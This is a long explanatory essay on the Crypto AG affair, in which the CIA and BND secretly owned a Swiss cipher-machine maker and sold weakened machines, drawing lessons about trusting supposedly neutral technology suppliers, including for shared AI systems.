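# Crypto AG and the risk that a neutral technology supplier secretly serves one side

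## Crypto AG, its machines and the sources for what happened

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that built cipher machines, which governments, armies and embassies use to scramble messages before sending them. Between 1952 and 2018 it sold them to well over a hundred countries. From 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly owned the company, jointly with the West German Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND) until the early 1990s. The agencies had the company sell most customers machines whose messages the agencies could read. The customers did not know this, and neither did nearly all of the people who designed, built and sold the machines.

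Crypto AG sold cipher machines to India and Pakistan, and to Iran and Iraq. None of them would have bought a machine from its neighbour, but a Swiss one seemed safe. Crypto AG was a neutral supplier, a firm that rival customers trust because it appears to belong to neither side. Anyone who wants rival states to rely on a shared AI system, for example to check whether each is keeping an arms agreement, faces the same difficulty, because someone has to build and host the system.

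### What a cipher machine does

A cipher machine turns a readable message, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like a random string of characters. A matching machine at the other end turns it back. The result depends on the algorithm, a fixed procedure built into the gears or circuits, and on the key, a secret setting that sender and recipient share and change regularly. Cryptographers assume that an enemy will eventually capture or buy a machine and work out its algorithm, so a good design must stay secure as long as the key stays secret.

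Most of Crypto AG's machines used the key to generate a long run of numbers, the keystream, and combined it with the message one character at a time. Suppose the letters A to Z stand for 0 to 25. To encipher a T, which is 19, when the keystream supplies 11, the machine adds the two, gets 30, takes away 26 and prints the letter for 4, which is E. The recipient's machine holds the same key, generates the same 11, subtracts it and recovers the T. The next letter meets a different number, so a second T will probably come out as something other than E. (The firm's mechanical machines used a slight variant of this sum.)

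From the mid-1960s the company moved from wheels to electronics. Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, who run the Crypto Museum, a Dutch online collection of cipher equipment, explain the basic circuit in *Operation RUBICON*. The circuit is a shift register, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step the bits move one place to the left. The bit that drops off the end joins the keystream, and the circuit fills the empty cell with the sum of the bits in a few chosen cells, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The starting contents are the key. A simple 16-cell register repeats its output after at most 65,535 steps, so real machines combined several registers in more complicated ways.

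Such a keystream only looks random, however long it is, because the machine computes it. The cipher is secure only if nobody can work out the rest of the keystream from a part of it. An eavesdropper who guesses that a telegram opens with the ambassador's usual greeting can subtract the greeting from the ciphertext and recover a short stretch of keystream. That stretch is useless if the algorithm is sound, but it may be enough to recover the whole message if the algorithm is poor. The clerk who typed the telegram sees no difference between the two cases. The intelligence services called a machine "readable" if they could break its algorithm and "unreadable" if they could not. Even with a readable machine, they had to intercept the message and spend computing time on it.

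Nobody can break a cipher whose key is a tape of truly random characters, as long as the message and never used again. But couriers have to carry fresh tape to every embassy, and clerks have to follow the rules. Türkiye relied on a one-time tape system for its diplomatic traffic until the mid-1980s but used it incorrectly, and according to the Crypto Museum both Western and Eastern bloc services read the messages.

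Machines that computed their own keystream were far more convenient, but for most of the twentieth century only a few industrialised countries had the engineers and mathematicians to design them. Other countries had to import them and often could not test how secure they were.

### Boris Hagelin and his company

Boris Hagelin (1892–1983) grew up near Baku, where his Swedish father managed the Nobel family's oil fields. The Russian Revolution ended any prospect of his succeeding his father, and in 1922 Emanuel Nobel gave him a job at a small Stockholm cipher firm in which the Nobel family had invested. He had a talent for cipher machines. In 1940, after Germany invaded Norway, he sailed from Italy to New York with two dismantled machines and drawings in his luggage, and sold the design to the US Army.

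The Army called it the M-209. Greg Miller described how it worked in a Washington Post investigation, which the Daily Herald also ran as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. For each letter, the operator set a dial and pushed down a crank, and the machine printed the enciphered letter on a strip of paper for a signaller to send in Morse code. The Army assumed that the Germans could break the cipher within hours, but that was good enough for orders about troop movements, which were out of date by then. A typewriter factory in Syracuse built about 140,000 of the machines.

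The business nearly failed after the war. Hagelin, back in Sweden, sold only 54 machines in 1947. He resented Swedish taxes, and he wanted to sell to Indonesia, Türkiye and Egypt, but the Swedish signals intelligence service would not allow it. So he moved to Zug in Switzerland, where export rules were looser, and opened Crypto AG there in 1952 with two employees, an engineer and the engineer's wife.

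Crypto AG came to dominate its trade, and the Crypto Museum puts its share of the world market in the 1970s at 80 to 90 percent. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. Saudi Arabia was its biggest customer in 1981, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. The Soviet Union and China never bought from it.

In the early 1950s Hagelin informally agreed with William Friedman, then the leading American codebreaker, to keep his best machines from countries Washington did not approve. In November 1960 the CIA turned this into a written licence agreement and paid him for the lost sales. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND secretly bought the company in equal shares, in an operation they called Thesaurus and, from 1987, Rubicon. The Germans agreed to leave in 1993 and handed their shares to the CIA in June 1994. In 2018 the company's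 business was split up and sold. On 11 February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF of Germany and SRF of Switzerland disclosed the operation. That November the Control Delegation (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, published its own inquiry, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020).

### How good the sources are

People had suspected Crypto AG for decades by then. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier on Security, 2020), the security expert Bruce Schneier remarked that the real news was the documents, not the rigging. The account of what happened therefore depends heavily on those documents.

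The central source is *MINERVA: A History*, named after the code name for the company. The CIA's in-house historians completed the 96-page document in 2004. According to the Control Delegation's rough reconstruction, the Americans wrote it with help from BND representatives, and the German side apparently received a copy around 2005 and later added comments. This annotated bundle then reached the press, but nobody has said publicly who passed it on.

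Some Swiss readers at first doubted that the MINERVA document was real. Intel Today's *CRYPTO AG — “MINERVA A History”* (2020) quoted a report in NZZ am Sonntag in which someone who claimed to have seen the document compared its language to a cheap novel's and found it oddly full of exclamation marks. The CIA and the BND declined to comment, though American and German officials did not dispute that the papers were genuine. The Control Delegation got a copy and supporting information from the Swiss intelligence service and concluded that the document was undoubtedly authentic.

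Although the MINERVA history is authentic, the same committee found its passages on Switzerland often imprecise and in places demonstrably false. The committee suspected that the American authors knew little about how the Swiss state works, but thought they had recorded in good faith what their contacts told them. These errors matter most where the history names individuals, and its claim that a particular Swiss politician knew of the CIA link is little more than a lead. Kaspar Villiger, a former defence minister, denied any knowledge of the link and called the CIA documents "not correct", according to Swissinfo's *Ex-cabinet members had knowledge of Crypto business dealings, say papers*. Swissinfo's *Former Swiss defence minister denies knowledge of Crypto-CIA links* reports that Georg Stucky, a board member whom the chief executive had supposedly informed, said he had no recollection of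 it.

There are slips outside the Swiss passages too. The CIA's historians had Peter Jenks, the mathematician at the National Security Agency (NSA) who found a way to weaken electronic machines, dying of cancer in 1979. The Crypto Museum established that he left the agency that year and died ten years later. (A few paragraphs on, its own page still mentions his "untimely death" among the troubles of 1979.)

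Miller used an oral history that BND officials compiled in 2008, and Reuvers and Simons list eight internal German documents, most of them dated between 2008 and 2012. Because BND people helped with the American history and Germans later wrote comments on it, agreement between the two sides counts for less than it seems to. Their disagreements are more useful. By the CIA's account, it kept sharing intelligence with the Germans after they left, as promised. But a BND officer recalled that the Americans altered some of the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read them.

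The journalism and the museum's reconstruction are not independent of each other either. Reuvers and Simons advised the reporting team on technical matters and worked from the same leaked papers. They add much engineering knowledge and close attention to dates. Where they and Miller differ, the cause may be trivial. Miller gives the price of the company in 1970 as about 5.75 million dollars, while the museum gives 25 million francs, or "~ US$ 7 million". At the exchange rate then, a little over four francs to the dollar, 25 million francs was close to Miller's figure. The terms of the 1960 licence are harder to reconcile. Miller gives 855,000 dollars plus a retainer of 70,000 a year, and the museum gives 600,000 plus 75,000 a year.

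Evidence from outside the leak also supports the main claims. Friedman left his papers to a library in Virginia, where the author James Bamford found them while researching a book published in 1982. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, the US government then argued that their release had been an error and reclassified them. The NSA released part of the collection in 2014, heavily redacted. The papers document the understanding of the 1950s but are too old to show who owned the firm after 1970. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun obtained the minutes of an August 1975 meeting at Motorola, which list an NSA employee and a CIA employee as consultants to Crypto AG. Former engineers have also said on the record that management made them use weak algorithms.

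The Swiss investigation is the best check because it draws on another state's files, some from the 1970s. The Control Delegation questioned 32 current and former federal officials, including every former head of the foreign intelligence service, and obtained operational records that the service had kept in a converted bunker. It concluded that Swiss intelligence had reliable information from autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. Peter Koop translated the summary into English in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The files have gaps because Swiss services destroyed records over many years, some as late as 2011 to 2014. A further report of about 90 pages by a former federal judge went only to the Delegation and the government. Even so, the secret ownership and the deliberate weakening of the machines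 are very well established by the standards of espionage history.

The figures for how much the owners gained come from people describing their own success. The CIA's historians credited Crypto AG machines with roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded at times in the 1980s, and wrote that 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic was readable. They also estimated what the NSA would have read without the company, which can only be a guess. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the Iran hostage crisis, told Miller on the record that the agency could answer about 85 percent of President Carter's questions about Iranian reactions. The journalists published no decryption records to test such figures against, and the Swiss inquiry was about what officials in Bern knew, not how much the owners gained.

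According to the CIA history, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's Crypto AG traffic during the Falklands War of 1982. But the Crypto Museum, citing the Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs, says that the NSA refused to help the British and that the Dutch navy showed them how to break the machines. Both accounts could be partly true. It seems safest to believe the services' claim that they read a great deal, and to treat the percentages as their own estimates.

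The evidence is thinnest for the last two decades of the operation. The CIA history stops with the German departure, apart from a remark that the operation was "still alive and well" at the turn of the century. The claim that the CIA kept the company until 2018 rests largely on current and former officials whom Miller does not name.

Only a small circle of people can check the quotations in context, because the full text has not been published. The source let the journalists read all of it but insisted that they publish only excerpts. In November 2020 the Control Delegation noted that the press had not made the document public. The Crypto Museum, on a page last revised in September 2025, lists it as unreleased and says it will remain so because it contains people's real names. The Black Vault's *crypto ag* archive of documents requested under freedom of information law includes a two-page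 "Glomar" response from the CIA, a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies that any records exist.

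## Why buyers took neutrality as a guarantee, and what it showed

Far more is known about how Crypto AG sold Swiss neutrality than about how its customers weighed it. The sales pitch outlasted the company. In 2018 the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde took over its international business, possibly without knowing about the CIA's involvement. A year later an interviewer asked him whether he could guarantee the firm's independence. In his reply, which the Crypto Museum (2019) keeps online, he called independence "what differentiates us from other providers" and mentioned neutral Switzerland, its liberal export policy and the "total transparency and verifiability" that customers enjoyed.

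In the summary that Koop translated in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG*, the Control Delegation wrote that companies based in Switzerland profit from the country's neutral image, and that foreign intelligence services may therefore want to use them as cover. Customers also had other reasons to buy from Crypto AG. It dominated the market, and some of its rivals needed an export licence from a NATO government. How often neutrality decided a sale is unknown.

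### Four meanings of "neutral"

A buyer who calls a supplier neutral may be referring to its home country's foreign policy, its ownership, its product's design, or how it treats its customers. Crypto AG's customers could observe Switzerland's foreign policy, but they took the rest largely on trust.

Buyers could infer very little about a cipher machine from Swiss foreign policy. foraus (2022), a Swiss think tank, describes neutrality as a changeable instrument that serves the country's own independence. This neutrality is based on the law of war, and foraus strictly separates it from economic and moral neutrality. Ammann (2022) points out in the bulletin of the Swiss Academy of Humanities and Social Sciences that it imposes few binding duties. They come from the Hague Conventions of 1907 and from custom, and include staying out of wars between states and not supplying weapons for them. These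 duties bind the state, and under the 1907 convention on land war, a neutral state need not even stop private companies from exporting arms to the belligerents.

The Geneva law professor Marco Sassòli (2021), in *Die schweizerische Neutralität und der Fall Crypto AG*, tried to apply this law to the case and found it so outdated that it hardly fits. He thinks Switzerland may have breached its duty of impartiality, but only where a customer was in an armed conflict with the United States while Crypto AG was supplying it. That leaves out most customers in most years. (He judges the Swiss secret services more harshly under neutrality policy, because they put the credibility of Swiss neutrality at risk.)

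Ownership is a separate matter, since foreigners can own a Swiss company. Crypto AG had a Swedish founder, and from the beginning its shares were held by a Liechtenstein holding company that hid the identity of its owners. When the old rumours came back around 2000, the chief executive, Armin Huber, denied them in a press statement. According to the Crypto Museum, he argued that the impenetrable holding made any third-party involvement impossible. That argument is strange, because the same secrecy could hide a third party.

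A product is neutral in its design if it protects every customer against every eavesdropper, including the manufacturer. Treating customers equally is not enough. India and Pakistan both appear among the targets in the leaked papers. If Crypto AG's owners could read messages from both countries' machines, neither country gained an advantage over the other from the purchase, and both lost their secrets to the owners, who could then pass on whatever suited them.

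A supplier is neutral in its conduct if it sells to everyone on the same terms and tells everyone the same truth. Crypto AG was failing to do this long before the CIA and BND bought it. The National Security Archive describes a 1951 meeting between Hagelin and Friedman at the Cosmos Club in Washington as the foundation of their understanding. Hagelin kept the Americans informed about his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished prototype of his new machine, the CX-52. The 1960 licence let him sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, while an attached chart governed sales to everyone else. Being an ally gave a country little protection, because the NSA later removed Greece, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Türkiye and Belgium from the list of countries that could have secure machines.

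At least one customer wanted a supplier that took sides. In 1979 the Argentine navy found a weakness in its Crypto AG machines and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires. The navy accepted a repair, but according to the Crypto Museum, the Argentines really wanted to attack their neighbours' messages and have the company promise not to warn them about the flaw.

### The argument from a Swiss address

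Spelled out, the buyer's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Switzerland takes no side in other countries' conflicts.
2. A Swiss company shares its country's position.
3. A company that sells secrecy would lose its business if customers caught it cheating, so it has every reason to be honest.
4. Its machines therefore favour nobody.

This is a reconstruction, but each step looks reasonable. The claim about Switzerland is fairly accurate in the military sense, although from 1993 Swiss intelligence knew about the weak machines and set out to exploit them too.

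Swiss neutrality does not oblige a company in Zug to be neutral, so buyers could not infer the company's neutrality from the country's. Hagelin moved there to keep control of his inventions and sell them to more countries, not to be impartial. The taxes and the blocked sales were part of his reason. According to a declassified NSA paper, he also moved his development work to Zug in 1948 because Swedish law let the government appropriate inventions it needed for national defence. The Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020) adds that Sweden restricted the export of cipher machines as armaments. While the move was still under way, he was also discussing with Friedman a plan that would have settled his family in the United States.

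A customer could infer from Crypto AG's Swiss address that the company was free to sell to it, but not what the company would put in its machines.

### What a hidden owner has to lose

The appeal to reputation is harder to dismiss, because Crypto AG really did have a great deal of business to lose.

Let G be what an owner gains by selling weak machines, p the chance that customers find out, and L what the owner loses if they do. Cheating is worthwhile when G is greater than p × L. For an ordinary manufacturer, G is close to zero, because a weak machine costs about as much to build as a strong one and sells for the same price. L could be the whole company, so even a small p should keep it honest.

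Hagelin's behaviour as a private owner fits this fairly well. By 1957 unsold CX-52s were piling up, and he secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the Americans' forbidden list. Left to the market, he sold good machines to willing buyers, and the CIA had to pay him to stop. From 1963 it added 10,000 dollars a year for sales efforts in countries that might be unprofitable but where the NSA wanted machines it could read.

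After 1970 the owners, the CIA and the BND, no longer needed anyone to pay them for cheating, because they had bought the company to read its customers' traffic. They had paid 25 million Swiss francs for it, roughly half of its 1975 sales of about 51 million. The company was also very profitable. Around 1980 it held some 20 million dollars in cash, and according to Miller's report in the Daily Herald, both services put their share of the profits into other operations. A commercial owner would have guarded the reputation of such a business carefully, but for the two services the money was a bonus.

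They also feared exposure, perhaps more than a commercial owner would have, because it would end their access as well as the sales. A manufacturer can remove the risk by selling sound machines and still have a profitable company, but an intelligence service that did the same would have little use for the company. It can instead lower p by hiding its ownership better, calming customers who complain and choosing weaknesses that are harder to find. So although the buyers were right that exposure would ruin the company, they were wrong to conclude that this would keep it honest.

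Several episodes suggest that intelligence mattered more than revenue at Crypto AG. Miller's article, as reprinted in The News International, describes a large shipment of machines to Nigeria. Two years later the sale had still produced no intelligence, so a company representative went to investigate and found the machines in a warehouse, still in their original packaging. An ordinary manufacturer has no need to investigate when a customer has paid for goods but never unpacks them.

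In 1987 Crypto AG's chief executive, Heinz Wagner, was about to enter a joint venture with RanData, an Australian manufacturer. The CIA discovered that Australian intelligence had no control over RanData and ordered him to cancel. That was also the first year the company made no profit, and by the end of the decade its owners expected to have to put money in. A commercial owner might have tried to leave the business, but the CIA bought the German half, at a valuation of 17.1 million dollars.

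Reputation also protects buyers only if disappointed customers can switch to a better supplier. After years of complaints, the Egyptians switched to Mils Electronic in Austria, which the leaked papers describe as under BND control at the time. When Chile threatened to switch to the American maker Datotek, Crypto AG's mathematician replied that Datotek would not get an export licence. The Crypto Museum explains that he could safely say this because he knew the NSA would back him up.

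When customers found a flaw and complained, the company usually repaired it, and the repaired machines were harder to break, even for the NSA. Fear for its reputation made Crypto AG careful about the weaknesses its customers could find, but it did nothing about the others.

### Why a trusted name attracts a buyer

The reputation that reassured customers also made Crypto AG worth taking over, because its secret owner would get the traffic of countries such as Libya, Iraq and Argentina as well as that of America's allies. French and German intelligence wanted to buy the company in 1967, and their envoy let Hagelin know that price would not be an obstacle. The Americans kept the French out of the final deal, and the French kept asking to join for decades.

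Wide trust in a supplier makes it somewhat more likely that the supplier has served its customers well so far, but also more likely that somebody has tried to capture it or soon will. From the outside, a customer sees the same respected firm whether or not it has been captured.

### Whether other neutral makers were safer

Crypto AG was not the only compromised supplier, according to a list the Crypto Museum compiled from unreleased CIA and BND papers. The list sorts cipher makers by whether Western services owned them, controlled them in some other way or had no hold over them. Five of the named firms came from countries that were neutral during the Cold War. Crypto AG and Omnisec, both Swiss, are listed as owned, Mils Electronic of Austria and Transvertex of Sweden as controlled, and only the Swiss firm Gretag as independent. Of the thirteen other named firms, most of them German, only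 RanData is listed as independent, and it came from Australia, one of America's closest intelligence allies. The difference between one in five and one in thirteen is too small for a government to have relied on a supplier's neutrality to protect its diplomatic messages.

The museum acknowledges that the list is incomplete, and it covers only firms that the services wrote about. "Control" also meant different things at different firms. The owner of TST Timmann, a small firm near Munich, readily agreed to make his algorithms readable, but the BND planted one of its own engineers there anyway, and he wrote the algorithms for several years. At other firms, control may have meant only keeping certain products from certain countries.

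Gretag, based in Regensdorf near Zürich, is the best case for the buyer's reasoning. It was Swiss, it courted the same governments as Crypto AG, and its later machines were good. According to the Crypto Museum's *Gretag*, the NSA could break most of the early models but read no more than 7 percent of the traffic from those built in the late 1970s. The leaked papers put the figure at 96 percent for Crypto AG's electronic machines around 1980. Both firms could truthfully call themselves Swiss, so the label did not help buyers tell which machines were secure.

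The services tried to buy Gretag, failed, and then tried to take its customers. According to the Crypto Museum, they decided that Crypto AG should release a portable device to compete with Gretag's Gretacoder 905, whose encrypted messages they could not read. Crypto AG lowered its prices to keep customers from leaving, and the BND ran smear campaigns against Gretag's equipment. A buyer who asked around in the trade could therefore have come to think better of Crypto AG's rigged machine than of Gretag's secure one.

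The evidence for Gretag's independence is strong because it comes from people who tried to end that independence. A BND officer, who had no reason to flatter the firm, wrote in 2011 that it was the biggest danger to the operation.

Gretag's later history is less clear. Its owner, the chemical company Ciba-Geigy, passed the foreign government business to the new firm Omnisec in 1987 and sold the remaining cipher business to the American telephone company AT&T in 1991. The Science Museum Group's *Gretag AG 1943* attributes the decision to sell to the owner's unease about espionage and "doubtful regimes", but its wording is so close to the Crypto Museum's that it hardly counts as an independent source. The Crypto Museum states in one place that the CIA got AT&T to buy the business, and in another that this is a reasonable assumption from the context. It also gives conflicting accounts of whether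 AT&T or Omnisec ended up with the encryption equipment for SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. CIA involvement in the sale is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish it.

Omnisec, a new firm, inherited Gretag's government customers. They had chosen a reliable manufacturer, but in July 1987 they learned that they would be dealing with a different company from October. According to the Crypto Museum's *Omnisec*, the firm could sell anywhere in the world from neutral Switzerland, and it became one of the most trusted in the trade.

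In November 2020 SRF reported that American intelligence had controlled Omnisec and that the company had sold manipulated devices. According to SecurityWeek's account of the findings, buyers of Omnisec's OC-500 series included UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, and several Swiss federal agencies, among them the intelligence services.

It is fairly well established that Omnisec sold weak equipment inside Switzerland. The Control Delegation had already found that a Swiss maker other than Crypto AG had sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large corporations, and that officials had realised this between 2002 and 2008. The committee did not name the firm, which SRF later identified as Omnisec. Swissinfo's *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices* quotes UBS as saying it had no indication that sensitive data had been exposed.

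The case for CIA control is more circumstantial. The leaked papers describe Omnisec's first owner, Urs Ingold, and its first director, Pierre Schmid, as well known to American intelligence, and call Ingold a patriot who saw himself as part of a broad Western alliance. Ueli Maurer, a professor at the technical university ETH Zürich who advised the firm, told SRF that the NSA had contacted Omnisec through him in 1989. According to the Crypto Museum, he said he turned the agency down. Daniel Stern, a journalist at the Swiss weekly WOZ, spent years asking where Omnisec's capital came from but never found conclusive proof. The company maintained that no intelligence service had ever influenced it. Some form of American control seems likely, but outright CIA ownership, which the museum asserts, is less certain.

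The Control Delegation was satisfied that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect what they bought. But Omnisec, another Swiss company, apparently did sell them weak machines, so buying from a Swiss supplier was not enough to protect even the Swiss authorities.

InfoGuard, a sister company of Crypto AG, protects banks and other critical infrastructure in Switzerland and had called itself independent. Zug4you (2020) reported that the CIA owned it from 2002 to 2018 through the same Liechtenstein company that controlled Crypto AG. This ownership alone does not show that InfoGuard's products were weak.

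**Mils Electronic**, which Western intelligence reportedly controlled, sold a largely sound product. Its founder, Willi Reichert, first built cipher equipment in Trier, West Germany. After the country joined NATO in 1955, new trade rules made it hard for him to sell to Morocco, Tunisia, Algeria and Egypt. In the mid-1960s he started again in Mils, a village near Innsbruck in neutral Austria, for much the same reasons Hagelin had moved to Zug.

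The Crypto Museum's *Mils Electronic* still credits Mils with a flawless record and calls it one of the last independent makers. The same page also reports that, according to leaked papers, the BND controlled the firm for a number of years and the CIA controlled it from the mid-1990s. The extent of that control is unclear, and the employees most likely knew nothing of the CIA's part. The evidence of control is thinner for Mils than for the other two firms, because it rests on a single set of unreleased papers.

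For many Mils customers, a hidden owner may not have mattered. Mils specialised in one-time tape, which is unbreakable as long as customers use it correctly. A hidden owner gains little from selling the machine that combines the tape with the message. Former employees told the museum that these customers always generated and distributed their own keys.

The remaining risk lay in the generator that made the tape, which Mils also sold. It drew random characters from electrical noise and had counters so that operators could check whether punched and unpunched positions came out about equally often. A rigged generator could pass this check and still produce a tape that its designer could predict. In the Trier years, some governments had not wanted to rely on a foreign source of randomness, so they built their own and bought from Reichert little more than the part that punched two identical tapes.

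## How the CIA and BND gained control and hid it

The leaked papers contain little about what "control" of Mils Electronic meant in practice. Much more is known about Crypto AG, where American officials had considerable power for almost twenty years before the CIA owned any of the company.

### Ownership and weaker forms of control

A hidden owner controls a supplier without the knowledge of its customers or, usually, most of its staff. An outsider can also influence a supplier without owning it. For example, an official may persuade the founder not to sell Egypt a good machine, but the founder can later change his mind. A licence binds the founder more firmly because he signs a contract and is paid for it, but he still runs the company and can let the contract lapse.

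A government can also use the law to control a supplier, as Sweden did when it stopped Hagelin from selling to certain countries. He escaped the restriction by moving abroad. In September 1951 the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), the NSA's predecessor, obtained a secrecy order on his American patent application for the new CX machine. Friedman was furious that AFSA was putting its relationship with Hagelin at risk. He also argued that secrecy was impossible, because Hagelin had already applied for the same patent in ten other countries, where the order had no force. AFSA withdrew the order six months later. Legal control is limited to a government's own jurisdiction, and customers can usually find out which laws bind a supplier, even if they never see a particular order.

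An owner can choose the chief executive, decide what the company makes and keep the profits. If the founder has sold the company, nobody inside it has the authority to refuse the new owner. Customers can't take the owner's interests into account if they don't know who the owner is.

### The understanding with Friedman

Reuvers and Simons (2015), in *The Gentleman's Agreement*, pieced together the early dealings from Friedman's papers. In May 1951 Friedman presented a plan to AFSA and the CIA. Hagelin would keep selling machines with breakable encryption to everyone, and the CIA would control sales of the CX machines. Hagelin would receive $700,000 and report on all his customers. AFSA's committee rejected the plan twice because it did not trust Hagelin, but he acted as though the committee had accepted it.

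In December 1953 Hagelin met Ralph Canine, the first director of the NSA. They agreed that the NSA would name countries that could not have Hagelin's best machines. Hagelin also promised that if he ever sold the company, the United States could buy it first or veto another buyer. Two days later the board that supervised American codebreaking rejected the deal. Some members objected that the list of forbidden countries would show Hagelin whose messages the NSA was reading. In January 1954 the two sides settled for a temporary "gentlemen's understanding".

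A year later Friedman spent a week at Hagelin's home in Zug and described their talks to his superiors in *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)* (Friedman, 1955). Hagelin and his son Bo went through their customers country by country. When Friedman asked whether the Egyptians minded not getting the CX, Hagelin answered, "We just stopped talking about the CX". Hagelin had been treating Yugoslavia like the Middle Eastern countries, but he immediately agreed when Friedman suggested treating it as a Soviet satellite for the moment.

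One evening after dinner, Friedman made the offer he had come to make. He told Hagelin to take his time, but Hagelin accepted immediately and said he would rather not have anything in writing. Hagelin also disliked being paid for not doing something. But he accepted favours, and thanked Friedman for helping to keep his son-in-law on active duty in the US Air Force and for finding his wife's cousin a job.

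The terms are blacked out in Friedman's report, but Reuvers and Simons filled them in after the 2020 disclosures. Hagelin would withhold the CX and his one-time tape machines from the forbidden countries and continue to supply information. In return, the NSA would write the manuals for the CX-52 and tell NATO that the machine was secure if used properly.

The Americans soon broke their side of the bargain. NSA officials refused to recommend the CX-52 to NATO, and the agency's codebreakers did not want to hand over the list of countries. Hagelin then began his secret sales to forbidden customers. In 1957 he told Friedman that he was tired of being "the only whipping boy" and had thought of merging with Siemens, the German electronics company, which was selling to countries that were closed to him. He still asked for permission in some cases. That year, according to the National Security Archive,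 the Americans refused his request to sell surplus M-209s to Argentina through France.

Hagelin cooperated partly out of friendship. But the Americans could also ruin his business by releasing their wartime M-209s, some of which dealers had already offered for as little as two dollars each. This threat gave Washington considerable influence over what he sold, although 347 machines still went where it did not want them.

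### From a licence to a purchase

The CIA took over the negotiations in 1958 and nearly bought Crypto AG the following year. According to the Crypto Museum, its negotiator, John Ferguson, an American lawyer in Paris, worked out a price of $2 million plus $50,000 a year. The money would pass through a Swiss front company, the Pan European Corporation, and a businessman named Eric Warburg would set up a firm to pose as the owner. But accountants found that Crypto AG was worth less than $2 million, and the NSA, whose consent the CIA needed, backed out in October 1959.

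The licence of November 1960 was the fallback. Hagelin kept the company and, despite his earlier scruples, accepted a lump sum of at least 600,000 dollars and a yearly fee. The front company remained in place to channel the payments. The agreement ran for at least five years and then renewed annually.

A licence on these terms gave the Americans far more than the old understanding had. Hagelin had assumed he could sell freely in Latin America. When the NSA finally admitted it cared about the region, he stopped advertising the CX-52 south of Mexico and persuaded Brazil to exchange the secure machines it had bought for a readable model. By 1969 Argentina was the only one of his customers that still had a machine the codebreakers could not attack. From the mid-1960s the NSA also designed the ciphers for the company's new machines, so the Americans influenced the product's design as well as who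 could buy it.

The arrangement depended on Hagelin, and when his wife died in November 1966, the CIA worried that he would retire. He was 74. American officials considered his son Bo a "wild card" and hid the partnership from him, although Bo had sat in on some of the talks with Friedman. By then Hagelin barely spoke to Bo. In 1962, without telling his son, Hagelin had named his plant manager, Sture Nyberg, as trustee of his estate so that Nyberg could handle a sale if Hagelin died first. Bo died in a car crash near Washington in November 1970, with no signs of foul play, according to Miller's report in the Daily Herald.

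In January 1967, André Mueller of the French cipher bureau offered to buy the company for the French and German governments. Hagelin telephoned his CIA case officer and asked for an urgent meeting. It emerged that Wilhelm Göing, deputy head of the German cipher authority (Zentralstelle für das Chiffrierwesen, or ZfCh), had made Nyberg the same offer two months earlier. Miller writes that Hagelin rebuffed the French, but in the museum's account he was more interested. He wanted American consent to a deal and by early 1969 was pressing for a decision.

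Göing then went to Washington and asked whether the Americans, who had been discussing the company for over a decade, wanted to be partners. The NSA declined, preferring only a technical role, and told the Germans to go ahead alone. It reconsidered that September, but only when Hagelin reported that the Germans were about to do so. Richard Helms, the CIA director, approved a joint purchase on condition that the French were "shut out".

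The BND could not cover its share from its own budget and did not want to tell politicians, so it asked Siemens to put up the money and become half-owner. Siemens backed out in December 1969, so the BND had to brief the Chancellor's intelligence coordinator, who was delighted and found the money.

Hagelin sold Crypto AG on 4 June 1970 for 25 million francs, paid in three instalments, and a pension for his second wife. The BND and the CIA recorded their partnership in a memorandum of 12 June. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), they signed their agreement in Munich.

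### The ownership chain

The buyers could hide their ownership behind a structure Hagelin already had in place. Around 1950, to save tax, he had placed Crypto AG under a Liechtenstein holding called Anstalt Europäische Handelsgesellschaft (AEH). An Anstalt is a legal entity that need not have shareholders, and whoever holds its founder's rights controls it. Officially, the rights to AEH belonged to Anstalt Domar, an entity created by the Liechtenstein law firm Marxer and Goop, but Domar had signed them over to Hagelin's private foundation in a blank assignment, a transfer document with an empty space for the new owner's name. This document could be passed to a new owner without any change in a public register.

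The Crypto Museum reconstructed how the services used this arrangement. On 1 June 1970, the West German federal property office, the Bundesvermögensverwaltung, sent the purchase money to Deutsche Treuhand-Gesellschaft, a trustee company in Munich. The next day, the trustee bought the founder's rights from Hagelin's foundation. Domar became the nominal owner again and issued a new blank assignment to the trustee. The trustee passed it to the property office, which gave it to the BND. On 12 June, the BND transferred half of its holding to the CIA.

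| Link | What it did | Whom it knew as the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Marxer and Goop | Ran Domar, the nominal owner, and answered enquiries | The trustee company |
| Deutsche Treuhand-Gesellschaft | Bought the rights from Hagelin's foundation | The federal property office |
| Federal property office | Supplied the money and passed on the papers | The BND |
| BND | Held everything until 12 June, then half | Itself and the CIA |
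| CIA | Held half from 12 June | Itself and the BND |

Crypto AG's own shares were bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds them. A Swiss bank kept them in the name of another German trustee, whose board members voted most of them on the owners' behalf.

An investigator who forced an intermediary to talk would have learned only about the next one. Even the German trustee did not know about the CIA. But the law firm had probably guessed that its client was unusual, because the BND's oral history describes the firm's annual salary as "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance".

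The services also hid how they shared the profits and removed incriminating records. The BND kept the books and, by its own account, handed the CIA its share in cash in an underground car park. In 1982, when Hagelin was 89 and in poor health, he let CIA officer Richard Schroeder go through the files in his study in Zug. Visitors were told that Schroeder was a historian researching Hagelin's life. Schroeder shipped the incriminating papers to CIA headquarters.

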